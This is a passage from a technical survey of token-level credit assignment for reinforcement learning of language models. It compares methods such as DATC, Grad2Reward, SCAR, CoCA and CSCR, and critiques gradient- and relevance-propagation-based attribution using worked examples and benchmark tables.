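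*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign but changes the comparison. Its method, DATC, estimates how the reward would change if training made a token more likely at the expense of the policy's other candidates for that position. This is closer to what training does than a comparison with a padding token, which the policy would never write in the middle of a sentence. DATC gives more weight to tokens whose reinforcement should raise the reward when the response has a positive advantage, and to tokens whose suppression should raise it when the advantage is negative. The weights range from 0.25 to 4 and average 1.

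Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO and P2T on general instructions, using a reward model that scores whole responses. The policy was Qwen3-14B-Base after brief supervised training. The first two columns show how often a judge model rated its responses above reference answers. The last column shows how often seven people chose each method's response as the best of four, across 120 prompts. A fourth method won the remaining four prompts.

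| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Prompts won with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 28.5% | 20 |
| P2T | 36.4% | 29.7% | 18 |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% | 78 |

P2T had no clear advantage over GRPO here. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they adapted P2T from reasoning steps to whole responses. If they treated each response as a single step and kept the original formula, the extra reward was spread over hundreds of tokens and would hardly have affected training. So P2T's success in mathematics may depend on having short steps with separate scores. DATC's advantage was much smaller when training started from the official instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 73.7% against 72.8% for GRPO.

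### Attributing a judge's verdict on one constraint

Process reward models are mainly available for mathematics, and a program that searches for "ride" has no gradient, but a judge model does. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses that gradient to attribute the judge's verdict to the response's tokens, one rubric item at a time. The judge answers True or False, and the method measures how the log-probability of that answer depends on each token. Each token's score is the gradient multiplied by the token's embedding, which equals P2T's estimate with a vector of zeros as the null token.

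A softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the item's points. A token that counted strongly against the verdict gets a share near zero, not a negative one. The method does this only for items that the judge marks True, so the wording of a constraint matters. Suppose Lila's story breaks a rule against using the word "ride". If the item is "avoids the word ride" and is worth five points, the verdict is False and no token gets any credit or blame. If the item is "uses the word ride" and is worth minus five, the verdict is True and the method divides the penalty among the tokens, ideally giving most of it to "ride". A missing phrase causes the same difficulty here as it does for a discriminator.

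*Grad2Reward* adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the response before computing advantages. A penalty on "ride" therefore also lowers the total for every earlier token, including those in "Lila didn't just", but not for any later one.

The experiments used medical and scientific questions, with a frozen copy of the original policy as the judge. *Grad2Reward* outperformed GRPO with one reward per response for all three policies, on all four benchmarks and with both of the stronger models that graded the final answers. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 39.5 with GRPO and 44.5 with *Grad2Reward*. Using a judge with 30 billion parameters raised the *Grad2Reward* score only to 45.9, so even a small model's verdicts contained useful information about individual tokens.

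Signed scores did better than unsigned ones in this setting. Replacing them with either of two common measures of the gradient's size lowered the HealthBench score, to 38.7 and 38.0, although one measure did slightly better on another benchmark. This does not directly contradict P2T's result, because P2T takes the absolute value after multiplying the gradient by the difference between embeddings, whereas these measures use only the gradient's size.

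### Shapley values

Even exact leave-one-out scores assign no blame to "ride" when it occurs twice in Lila's story. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by measuring each unit's effect in every possible combination with the others:

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

N is the number of units, and the sum runs over every set S of units that does not contain i. v(S) is the score of the text with only the units in S present. Equivalently, the value for i is the change in score when i is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the units one at a time.

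Let the score be 1 if the text does not contain "ride" and 0 if it does. The other words never change the score, so only the order of the two occurrences matters.

| Order of arrival | Change from first "ride" | Change from second "ride" |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | −1 | 0 |
| Second, then first | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 |

A leave-one-out score measures only the change when a unit arrives last, which is zero for both.

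Shapley values also add up to the difference between the score of the full text and the score of an empty one, which leave-one-out scores need not do. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which "I like apples" has a reward of 2.1 and an empty text has a reward of 0. The leave-one-out scores of the three words are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which total 2.4. The Shapley values are about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, which total 2.1 apart from rounding. A developer can therefore use Shapley values to spread the reward over a response without changing its total. Cao and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both use this property to argue that the best possible policy stays the same.

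The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional unit. A text of 20 tokens has more than a million combinations.

### Making Shapley values affordable

Cao and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. Their method, SCAR, uses single tokens as units in short responses and grammatical phrases or whole sentences in longer ones. It also approximates Shapley values with Owen values, which arrange the units in a hierarchy of groups. To evaluate a unit, SCAR varies the other members of its group but includes or removes every other group as a whole, so the number of reward-model runs grows with the square of the number of units. On a summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar.

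SCAR replaces missing units with blank spaces and gives each unit's Shapley value as a reward at the unit's last token. Unlike attention weights, these values can be negative. In the film review, "moving" received +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2. Surprisingly, "sit", from the phrase "disturbing to sit through", received a lower value (−1.8) than "disturbing" (−0.5).

The table shows the average reward on test prompts for three tasks, each with its own reward model.

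| Task | Reward at the end only | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the reward evenly helped much less than SCAR and hurt on the last task, so more frequent rewards alone do not explain the improvement. The scores come from the same reward models used to train the policies, and independent judge models found smaller differences. They preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time and its responses to instructions 56.3% of the time. Against attention-based credit, the figures were 60.3% and 54.9%.

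Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reward model that can sensibly score text with pieces missing. This is a problem for many constraints. Removing half the sentences from a story can bring it under a word limit or remove the question it was supposed to end with, and a reward model for tone may not have been trained on text full of gaps. Larger units also make the credit less precise. If the units are sentences, SCAR can attribute the violation to the last sentence of Lila's story but not to the word "ride".

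### Combining several attributions

Koo and colleagues treat every attribution as a noisy estimate and search for the best mixture. They use SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which hides different sets of tokens and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. A softmax turns each set of token scores into positive shares of the reward. The final token reward is a weighted average of these shares and the original reward for the whole response.

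Bayesian optimisation chooses the weights. It uses the results of earlier trials to estimate how well untested weights would work, then tries a promising combination. In each of 25 trials, Koo and colleagues trained the policy on only 80 samples and measured its average reward on validation prompts. They then ran full training with the best weights. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful. The win rate is against the model before reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

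| Token scores | Weights | Test reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| Attention | Fixed | 6.24 | 51.4% |
| SHAP | Fixed | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| LIME | Fixed | 5.86 | 54.4% |
| SHAP | Search | 5.99 | 55.8% |
| LIME | Search | 6.26 | 57.6% |
| SHAP and LIME | Search | 6.58 | 56.3% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention | Search | 5.74 | 51.0% |

With fixed weights, SHAP and LIME did not raise the test reward, although the judge preferred their responses. Searching for the weights improved both measures, and the combination of SHAP and LIME also had the highest reward and win rate on a second dataset. Adding attention as a third source lowered the reward below that of ordinary training. A successful search could have avoided this by giving attention a weight of zero, and Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials were probably too few to search the larger set of weights.

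## The case for using the policy's own sensitivity to the constraint

Relevance scores can also come from the policy itself, without token labels or a reward model. Developers run the policy over a finished response twice, once with the constraint in the prompt and once without. If adding the constraint changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens at some position, the constraint bears on the choice made there. The policy doesn't have to generate new text for this comparison.

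Suppose that after "Lila didn't just", the policy gives "ride" a probability of 0.8 without the ban in the prompt and 0.1 with it. The words about the wind in Lila's hair have almost the same probability either way. The ban might also make the policy less likely to begin the sentence with "Lila didn't just". A discriminator trained to mark the violating text would have no reason to highlight those opening words.

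The method works only if the policy already responds to the constraint. Otherwise, the two sets of predictions will be the same, and the method will penalise nothing.

### Weighting the response-level advantage

*CoRT*, published in July 2026, applies this idea to instruction following. There, the prompt already contains the constraints, so the second run uses a matching prompt that leaves them out. For each token, the method calculates:

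contrast = log p(token, with constraints) − log p(token, without constraints)

For "ride", this is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.08. *CoRT* turns the contrasts into weights, keeps them within set limits and normalises them over the response. It then multiplies the usual GRPO advantage by each token's weight. Because it removes all the constraints at once, it needs only one extra pass per response, whereas a discriminator needs one per constraint.

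Across several models, reward types and benchmarks, this method beat GRPO with the same response-level reward in the vast majority of comparisons, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. This is more than the average gain in *Rubrics to Tokens*, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show which method is better. *CoRT* describes its results only as competitive with those of learned token-level methods. It mainly argues that developers can get similar results without building and training a discriminator.

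Zhu and colleagues object that the weights are always positive, so every token's advantage has the same sign as the response's. In the earlier group of four responses, the story that broke only the ban on "ride" had an advantage of +1.41. Training makes the forbidden word more likely whether "ride" gets a weight of 1.5, for an advantage of +2.12, or a weight of 0.5, for an advantage of +0.71.

### A signed budget for each constraint

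CoCA, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this by calculating a separate credit for each constraint before dividing anything among tokens. The judge's verdict is 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. The constraint's budget is:

budget = points × (verdict − average verdict in the group) / total positive points in the rubric

The table gives the budgets for the same four responses, with one point for each constraint. Half of the responses meet each constraint, so all the averages are 0.5.

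| Response | Ban on "ride" | Length | Past tense | Closing question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

The totals are the ordinary response-level advantages, without division by the standard deviation. Responses 2 and 3 both total zero, but their separate budgets still distinguish them.

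In response 1, the budget for the ban is negative while the total is positive. Zhu and colleagues call this a credit conflict and measured how often it happens in ordinary rubric-based training. The response-level advantage opposed the credit of at least one criterion in 54.6% of responses to medical questions and 50.4% of responses to scientific ones. In these responses, a uniform advantage pushes at least some of the relevant text in the wrong direction. However, the rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question, and a response counted if even one criterion opposed the advantage, however small its budget, so the figures do not mean that half of all the credit was wrong.

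Unlike Grad2Reward, CoCA can penalise a violation however the rubric item is worded, because breaking the rule against "ride" produces a negative budget either way.

### Dividing the budget among tokens

To divide each budget, CoCA compares the policy's predictions with and without that one constraint. In these experiments only the judge normally sees the rubric, so the method adds the criterion to the end of the user's message, with an instruction to satisfy it or, for an item with negative points, to avoid the mistake it describes. The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of next-token probabilities and M is their average, then:

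divergence = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For example, suppose the policy's only candidates after "Lila didn't just" are "ride" and "pedal", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without the ban and 0.1 and 0.9 with it. The averages are 0.45 and 0.55, and the divergence is about 0.275.

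A softmax turns the divergences into weights that average 1 over the response:

weight = number of tokens × exp(β × divergence) / sum of exp(β × divergence) over all tokens

token advantage = sum over constraints of (budget × weight)

Because the weights average 1, each constraint's average credit per token still equals its budget. A larger β concentrates the credit on fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues set β to 5 for medicine and 3 for science.

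Suppose response 1 has 100 tokens, β is 5, and the ban changes the predictions only at "ride". To keep the arithmetic short, we spread the credit for the other three constraints evenly.

| | "ride" | Each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence for the ban | 0.275 | 0 |
| Weight for the ban | 3.85 | 0.97 |
| Credit from the ban | −0.48 | −0.12 |
| Credit from the other constraints | +0.375 | +0.375 |
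| Token advantage | −0.11 | +0.25 |

The forbidden word now gets a negative advantage in a response that training otherwise reinforces. The sign depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the ban. If the divergence at "ride" were below about 0.22, the word's advantage would still be positive, though smaller than that of the other tokens.

Because CoCA compares whole sets of predictions, it can also provide a signal when required text is missing. A discriminator trained on the labels in *Rubrics to Tokens* should mark nothing in a story that was required to end with a question but doesn't. Adding that constraint to the prompt may still change the predictions at the start of the last sentence, where the policy could have begun a question. CoCA would then put more of the penalty on the words there, although those words break no rule.

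Each constraint needs its own pass, so CoCA divides credit unevenly only for the two constraints with the largest budgets in each response. It spreads the credit for the other constraints evenly. Dividing credit unevenly for all constraints added only 0.5 points in medicine and 0.3 in science. Choosing the two constraints at random lowered the average score by 3.1 points.

### Results in medicine and science

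Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on medical and scientific questions and tested it on seven benchmarks, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The table includes two of the benchmarks and the average of all seven. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.7 | 55.3 |
| Standard rubric training | 47.5 | 51.6 | 60.3 |
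| CoRT | 48.0 | 47.7 | 60.7 |
| CoCA | 54.3 | 54.4 | 64.5 |

CoCA scored highest on all seven benchmarks. The strongest competing method, HeRL, which guides the policy with feedback on its failed attempts, averaged 61.4. Across three runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of CoCA's average was 0.17 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the lead. When a different judge graded the same responses, the gain over standard training was 3.4 points. CoCA also gained 4.1 points with Qwen3-4B, but only 1.3 with Olmo3-7B.

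Some of the change came from fixing specific failures. In medicine, standard training corrected 36.7% of the criteria that the original model had failed, and CoCA corrected 46.3%. CoCA also caused fewer new failures, on 8.6% of the criteria that the original model had satisfied, compared with 10.8% for standard training. Its medical responses became considerably longer, which may have given the judge more opportunities to find required content. Length can't be the whole explanation, because in the second half of the science run, CoCA's responses were shorter than those from standard training but earned a higher reward.

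The additional passes increased the time per training step by 3.8%. Standard training took 35 hours to reach its best score on the medical validation set, and CoCA passed that score after about 12.

*CoRT* did much worse here than in its own experiments, gaining 0.4 points over standard training. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to keeping separate credits for the criteria. The task may also matter, since *CoRT* was designed for prompts that already contain the constraints. Zhu and colleagues did not test a trained discriminator, so there is no direct comparison between CoCA and *Rubrics to Tokens*.

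### Sensitivity is not direction

On-policy self-distillation performed badly in the same experiments. It trains the policy to make the same predictions without the constraint in its prompt as it makes with it, which seems natural if adding the constraint improves the policy's responses. The policy that sees the constraint acts as the teacher. Used alone, self-distillation lowered the average score from 55.3 to 50.4, and adding it to standard rubric training lowered that method's score from 60.3 to 56.7.

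Zhu and colleagues give an example of how imitating a better teacher can make a policy worse. The policy chooses among three tokens:

| Token | Reward | Policy's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Copying the teacher completely would raise the policy's expected reward from 0.275 to 0.325. But a small step of their idealised training towards the teacher lowers it, because the step mainly takes probability away from B and about four fifths of that probability goes to C.

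He, Wu and Wang ran a more direct test in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (July 2026). They took 400 responses to 100 mathematical problems and ran the policy over each response with two opposite hints. In one hint they called the solution correct and praised its reasoning, and in the other they called it incorrect and condemned the reasoning. If the shifts in probability carried information about whether a token helped, the two hints should have moved token probabilities in opposite directions.

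More than 80% of the tokens hardly moved under either hint. About 8% to 10% moved noticeably under both, and of these, 91.4% to 95.8% moved in the same direction. Large shifts were common on words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical symbols usually moved very little. The digits may still be important, since a digit that the previous text fully determines will have a probability close to 1 under any prompt.

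He and colleagues repeated the test with other pairs of hints, this time counting every token in the vocabulary whose probability changed noticeably under the positive hint. The ranges cover several thresholds for what counts as noticeable. The remaining tokens changed only under the positive hint.

| Opposite hints | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong praise or condemnation | 77.2–79.1% | 13.2–15.3% |
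| The right answer marked correct or incorrect | 72.2–76.3% | 10.5–13.6% |
| A mild statement of the outcome | 88.9–92.2% | 4.9–5.8% |
| A correct or incorrect worked solution | 63.7–65.3% | 19.1–21.2% |

Training on the direction of the shifts failed badly. In one experiment, He and colleagues gave the policy the right answer as a hint and used the direction of each large shift to determine whether to reinforce or suppress its token. This reversed the sign of the advantage for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, depending on the threshold, but every version collapsed within about 30 updates. The policy ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

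Their own method, CSCR, ignores the direction and gives slightly less credit to the tokens that are most sensitive to the praise and condemnation. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of its two shifts in log-probability, ignoring signs. If s is below 0.05, its weight is 1. Otherwise:

weight = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − exp(−10 × (s − 0.05)))

A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 gets a weight of about 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8 before the method rescales the weights to average 1. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 71.2% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B.

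CSCR therefore reduces the credit given to sensitive tokens, while CoCA increases it. Even in mathematics, the training results do not completely rule out CoCA's choice, since increasing the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also improved on GRPO, though less than reducing it did. But reducing it by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse, perhaps because a policy needs some training on connecting words to reason coherently.

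### Signed and unsigned scores

Zhu and colleagues also found that a signed measure performed poorly. They tried three alternatives to the Jensen–Shannon divergence for measuring how the constraint changes the predictions. Two were versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also compares whole sets of probabilities but has no upper limit.

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 64.5 |
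| Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence | 61.7 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler divergence | 59.2 |
| Signed log-ratio of the written token | 54.2 |

The signed log-ratio, the same kind of contrast that *CoRT* starts from, scored 10.3 points below the unsigned divergence and slightly below the untrained model. The sign may not explain the whole gap, because the log-ratio also has no upper limit and uses only the token the policy wrote, not the alternatives.

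If CoCA uses the log-ratio as the relevance score, the formula for the weights also puts the penalty in the wrong place. "Ride" gets −2.08, the lowest score in Lila's story, so the softmax gives it almost no weight, and nearly all of the penalty for breaking the ban falls on the other words. When a response meets a constraint, the same measure would give the most credit to words that the constraint made more likely, which is much more sensible.

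A method published in November 2026 uses the sign differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Experience Twice*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, ALFWorld, and on purchases in a simulated online shop, WebShop. Their method, ORSD, lets the policy write its own rubrics during training. The policy makes eight attempts at a task and then, without seeing the rewards, writes four candidate rubrics describing useful steps and mistakes to avoid. A separate model scores each attempt against each rubric, and ORSD keeps the rubric whose scores best match the ranking of the attempts by reward. It then adds a small signed correction to each token's advantage:

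token advantage = GRPO advantage + 0.01 × (log p with the rubric − log p without it)

| Model | Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 53.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ORSD | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 74.1% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | ORSD | 77.4% | 77.1% |

The choice of rubric mattered, especially for the larger model. On WebShop, Qwen3-4B reached only 67.6% when the policy wrote and used a single rubric, and 69.9% when ORSD chose at random among four.

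Here the sign acts directly on the token. If the rubric contained the ban on "ride", the correction for that word would be about −0.02, which is in the right direction but too small to change the sign of the GRPO advantage unless that advantage is already close to zero. This may explain why ORSD avoided the collapse that He and colleagues saw when they let the direction of a shift override the outcome. *Using Experience Twice* acknowledges that the gap measures the policy's response to the rubric, not whether a token is correct. It did not test an unsigned version, so the results do not show how much the sign contributed.

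*CriPO* (2026) uses the direction of a probability shift only to locate text. When a response has a negative advantage but satisfies some criteria, the method instructs the policy to change or delete the parts that satisfy them. It then protects the tokens that become improbable under this instruction by removing or reversing their negative advantage, depending on whether any response with a positive advantage also meets the criterion.

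These findings are compatible if the meaning of a shift depends on what the added text specifies. Telling the model that a solution is brilliant gives it no information about which numbers the solution should contain, so the praise mostly affects tone and connecting words. A ban on "ride" concerns specific words, so a drop in probability is much more informative. The worked solutions in the experiments by He and colleagues fit this explanation, since they contained the most specific information and produced the most reversals, although most shifts still went the same way.

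The opposite-hint test could check this for constraints. Researchers could run the policy over Lila's story twice, once with an instruction to avoid "ride" and once with an instruction to use it. Subtracting one log-probability from the other would cancel any shift that both instructions cause, such as a general change in style, and leave the part specific to the word. If "ride" moved in opposite directions while "Wait" and "But" did not, the sign would be useful for locating text, and the verdict could still decide whether to reward or penalise it. Repeating the CoCA comparison with the absolute value of the log-ratio would also show how much of the 10.3-point loss came from the sign. RLCSD already makes a similar contrast between correct and incorrect solutions in mathematics, but it beat GRPO by less than half a point on average in tests by He and colleagues.

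## The case against trusting gradient and relevance-propagation scores

CoCA and similar methods run the policy with and without a constraint, so they measure how the constraint changes its predictions. Attribution methods usually estimate an effect instead of measuring it. P2T and Grad2Reward, for example, use a gradient rather than replacing a token and scoring the new text. Sceptics object that these estimates can be badly wrong, and they can show this with functions simple enough to work out by hand.

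### Gradients and saturation

For a model with output f and inputs xᵢ, the two simplest scores are the gradient itself and the gradient multiplied by the input:

gradient = ∂f/∂xᵢ

gradient times input = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input. Gradient times input is supposed to estimate the effect of a much larger change, setting the input to zero. The estimate is exact if the function f is a straight line, but for f(x) = x² at x = 3 it is 18, while setting x to 0 changes the output by only 9.

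It can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0 even though setting x to 0 changes the output by 1, a failure called saturation.

The ban on "ride" works the same way. If x is the number of times a story uses the word, f is 1 whenever the word appears. With two occurrences the function is flat, so the gradient and the leave-one-out score are both zero even though the word causes the violation. A gradient can also fail with a single "ride", if the reward model's violation score is so close to 1 that a slight change to the word's embedding doesn't affect it.

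Some of this error cancels out. If only the model's final output is saturated, every token's gradient shrinks by the same factor, and P2T removes that factor when it turns influences into shares. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can shrink some tokens' gradients and not others, which moves credit to the wrong tokens.

Gradients in deep networks can also be noisy, changing erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad, from 2017, is meant to reduce this noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient times input and SmoothGrad on the language model Llama 2 by replacing tokens in order of their scores and measuring the effect on the output. A random order scores about 0 on this test. On film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.12 and SmoothGrad 0.25. On Wikipedia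 text, SmoothGrad scored −2.22, far worse than random.

Hu and colleagues defend gradients for a limited purpose. DATC uses them only to predict the effect of a slight shift in the policy's probabilities, and gradients are well suited to small changes.

However, even when the probabilities change only slightly, the policy still writes either "ride" or "pedal", so the reward model never receives a mixture of the two. To get a gradient, DATC treats the reward model as if its input were an average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If training moves one percentage point of probability from "ride" to "pedal" and the rest of the response stays the same, the expected reward changes by 1% of the difference between the two responses' rewards. DATC estimates that difference linearly, so saturation can still distort the estimate. Hu and colleagues prove that their weights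 never have a lower predicted gain than GRPO's uniform weights, but the proof holds only under this approximation.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline input b, which should contain no relevant information, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to the actual input x:

integrated gradient = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

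In the saturation example, let b be 0 and x be 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The method also satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b). In practice it takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, compared with one for P2T.

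The score for the same input depends on the baseline. With b = 0.5 it is 0.5, and with b = 1 it is 0, because the output has already reached its maximum at that baseline. Each score is correct for its own baseline, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. P2T requires the same choice, and a bad one can cancel its benefit. With the end-of-turn marker as the null token, Wu and colleagues got 50.3% average accuracy, against 50.6% when every token received its step's reward.

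The path from the baseline to the input also affects the scores. Suppose a judge rates a response on two qualities and its overall score is the lower of the two, min(x₁, x₂). The ratings are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients follow a straight line, along which the first rating is always lower, so they assign it the whole score of 1 and the second rating nothing. Shapley values raise the ratings one at a time and average over both orders, which gives each rating 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but they concede that preferring one of these two answers "seems somewhat subjective".

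Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from cases like this that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also list deliberate manipulation as a known failure, because researchers have shown that small adversarial changes can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the baseline, path and other choices behind each map.

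### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Its conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total. When a unit adds up its weighted inputs, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

relevance of input i = (xᵢwᵢ / Σ xₖwₖ) × relevance of the unit

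If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a unit with a relevance of 10, they receive relevance scores of 6 and 4. In a network made only of such sums, these scores exactly match the leave-one-out scores, and computing them takes one backward pass.

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also multiply and rescale values. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed that gradient times input is itself a relevance rule, but breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer. One is layer normalisation, which rescales a set of values to a standard size. Doubling all its inputs leaves the output almost unchanged, so the inputs' gradient-times-input scores sum to almost zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical stabilising constant of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

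The other is attention, where the model multiplies information from each token (the value) by a weight that determines how much of it to use. Ali and colleagues' method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants, so in attention all the relevance goes to the values. Achtibat and colleagues object that this leaves out the computation that set the weights. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so the weights get half, which the method passes back through the softmax that produced them.

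These rules did much better than gradients in the Llama 2 test. On Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. But researchers have kept finding gaps in the rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks between attention layers, and *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions ignore the encoding of word order and so violate conservation.

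### One product, two sets of scores

Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attribution scores, a property called implementation invariance. They showed that LRP lacks this property, although gradients have it.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products has the same fault. Its example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule splits the relevance of 24 equally, giving 12 to the bracket and 12 to the 4. It then splits the bracket's 12 equally, giving 6 to the 2 and 6 to the 3. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4) instead, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

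The table compares these results with the scores that other methods give for the same product, with zero as the baseline.

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal division, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

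Leave-one-out gives every number a score of 24 because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Conservation doesn't allow this, since the scores must add up to 24. A method that satisfies conservation therefore cannot also match leave-one-out scores whenever inputs interact.

AttnLRP's rule would give 8 to each number if it treated the product as a single three-way multiplication. You et al. suggest a similar repair for transformers, merging larger blocks of the attention calculation before propagating relevance. A defender could also point out that a developer uses one reward model with one fixed implementation, so the scores are reproducible throughout training. But reproducibility doesn't justify giving the 4 twice as much credit as the 2.

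You and colleagues then tested the effect on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and outputs but grouped their attention products differently. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, as the theory predicts, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with the effect of removing an input. Neither network had a softmax. In ordinary attention, a softmax separates the two products and prevents this direct regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error is in a normal language model.

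### The softmax step

You et al. argue that AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax is a second source of error. When a softmax receives equal scores, it gives every token the same weight. Relevance propagation can then spread relevance over all the tokens, even if removing any one of them would hardly matter. The rule also uses a linear approximation around the current scores, which can miss the large change caused by removing a token.

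CP-LRP skips the softmax, so comparing it with AttnLRP gives an idea of how much the softmax matters. You et al. used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the average correlation between each method's token scores and the leave-one-out scores.

| Method | SST, single sentences | IMDB, full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
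| Attention weights combined across layers | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You and colleagues suggest this is because words in longer reviews overlap more in meaning. They also conclude that the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since skipping it in only the last six of twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55. The IMDB results are less clear because skipping it in layer 9 alone raised the correlation to 0.28, but skipping it in layer 11 alone lowered it to 0.21.

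An attribution can disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong, because leave-one-out scores have faults of their own, as the repeated "ride" shows. In a deletion test on the same reviews, both versions of LRP did slightly better than leave-one-out on SST and about twice as well on IMDB. But leave-one-out is a fair standard for P2T, because P2T uses the gradient to approximate leave-one-out scores. Neither Wu and colleagues nor You and colleagues report how accurate that approximation is.

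### The impossibility theorem

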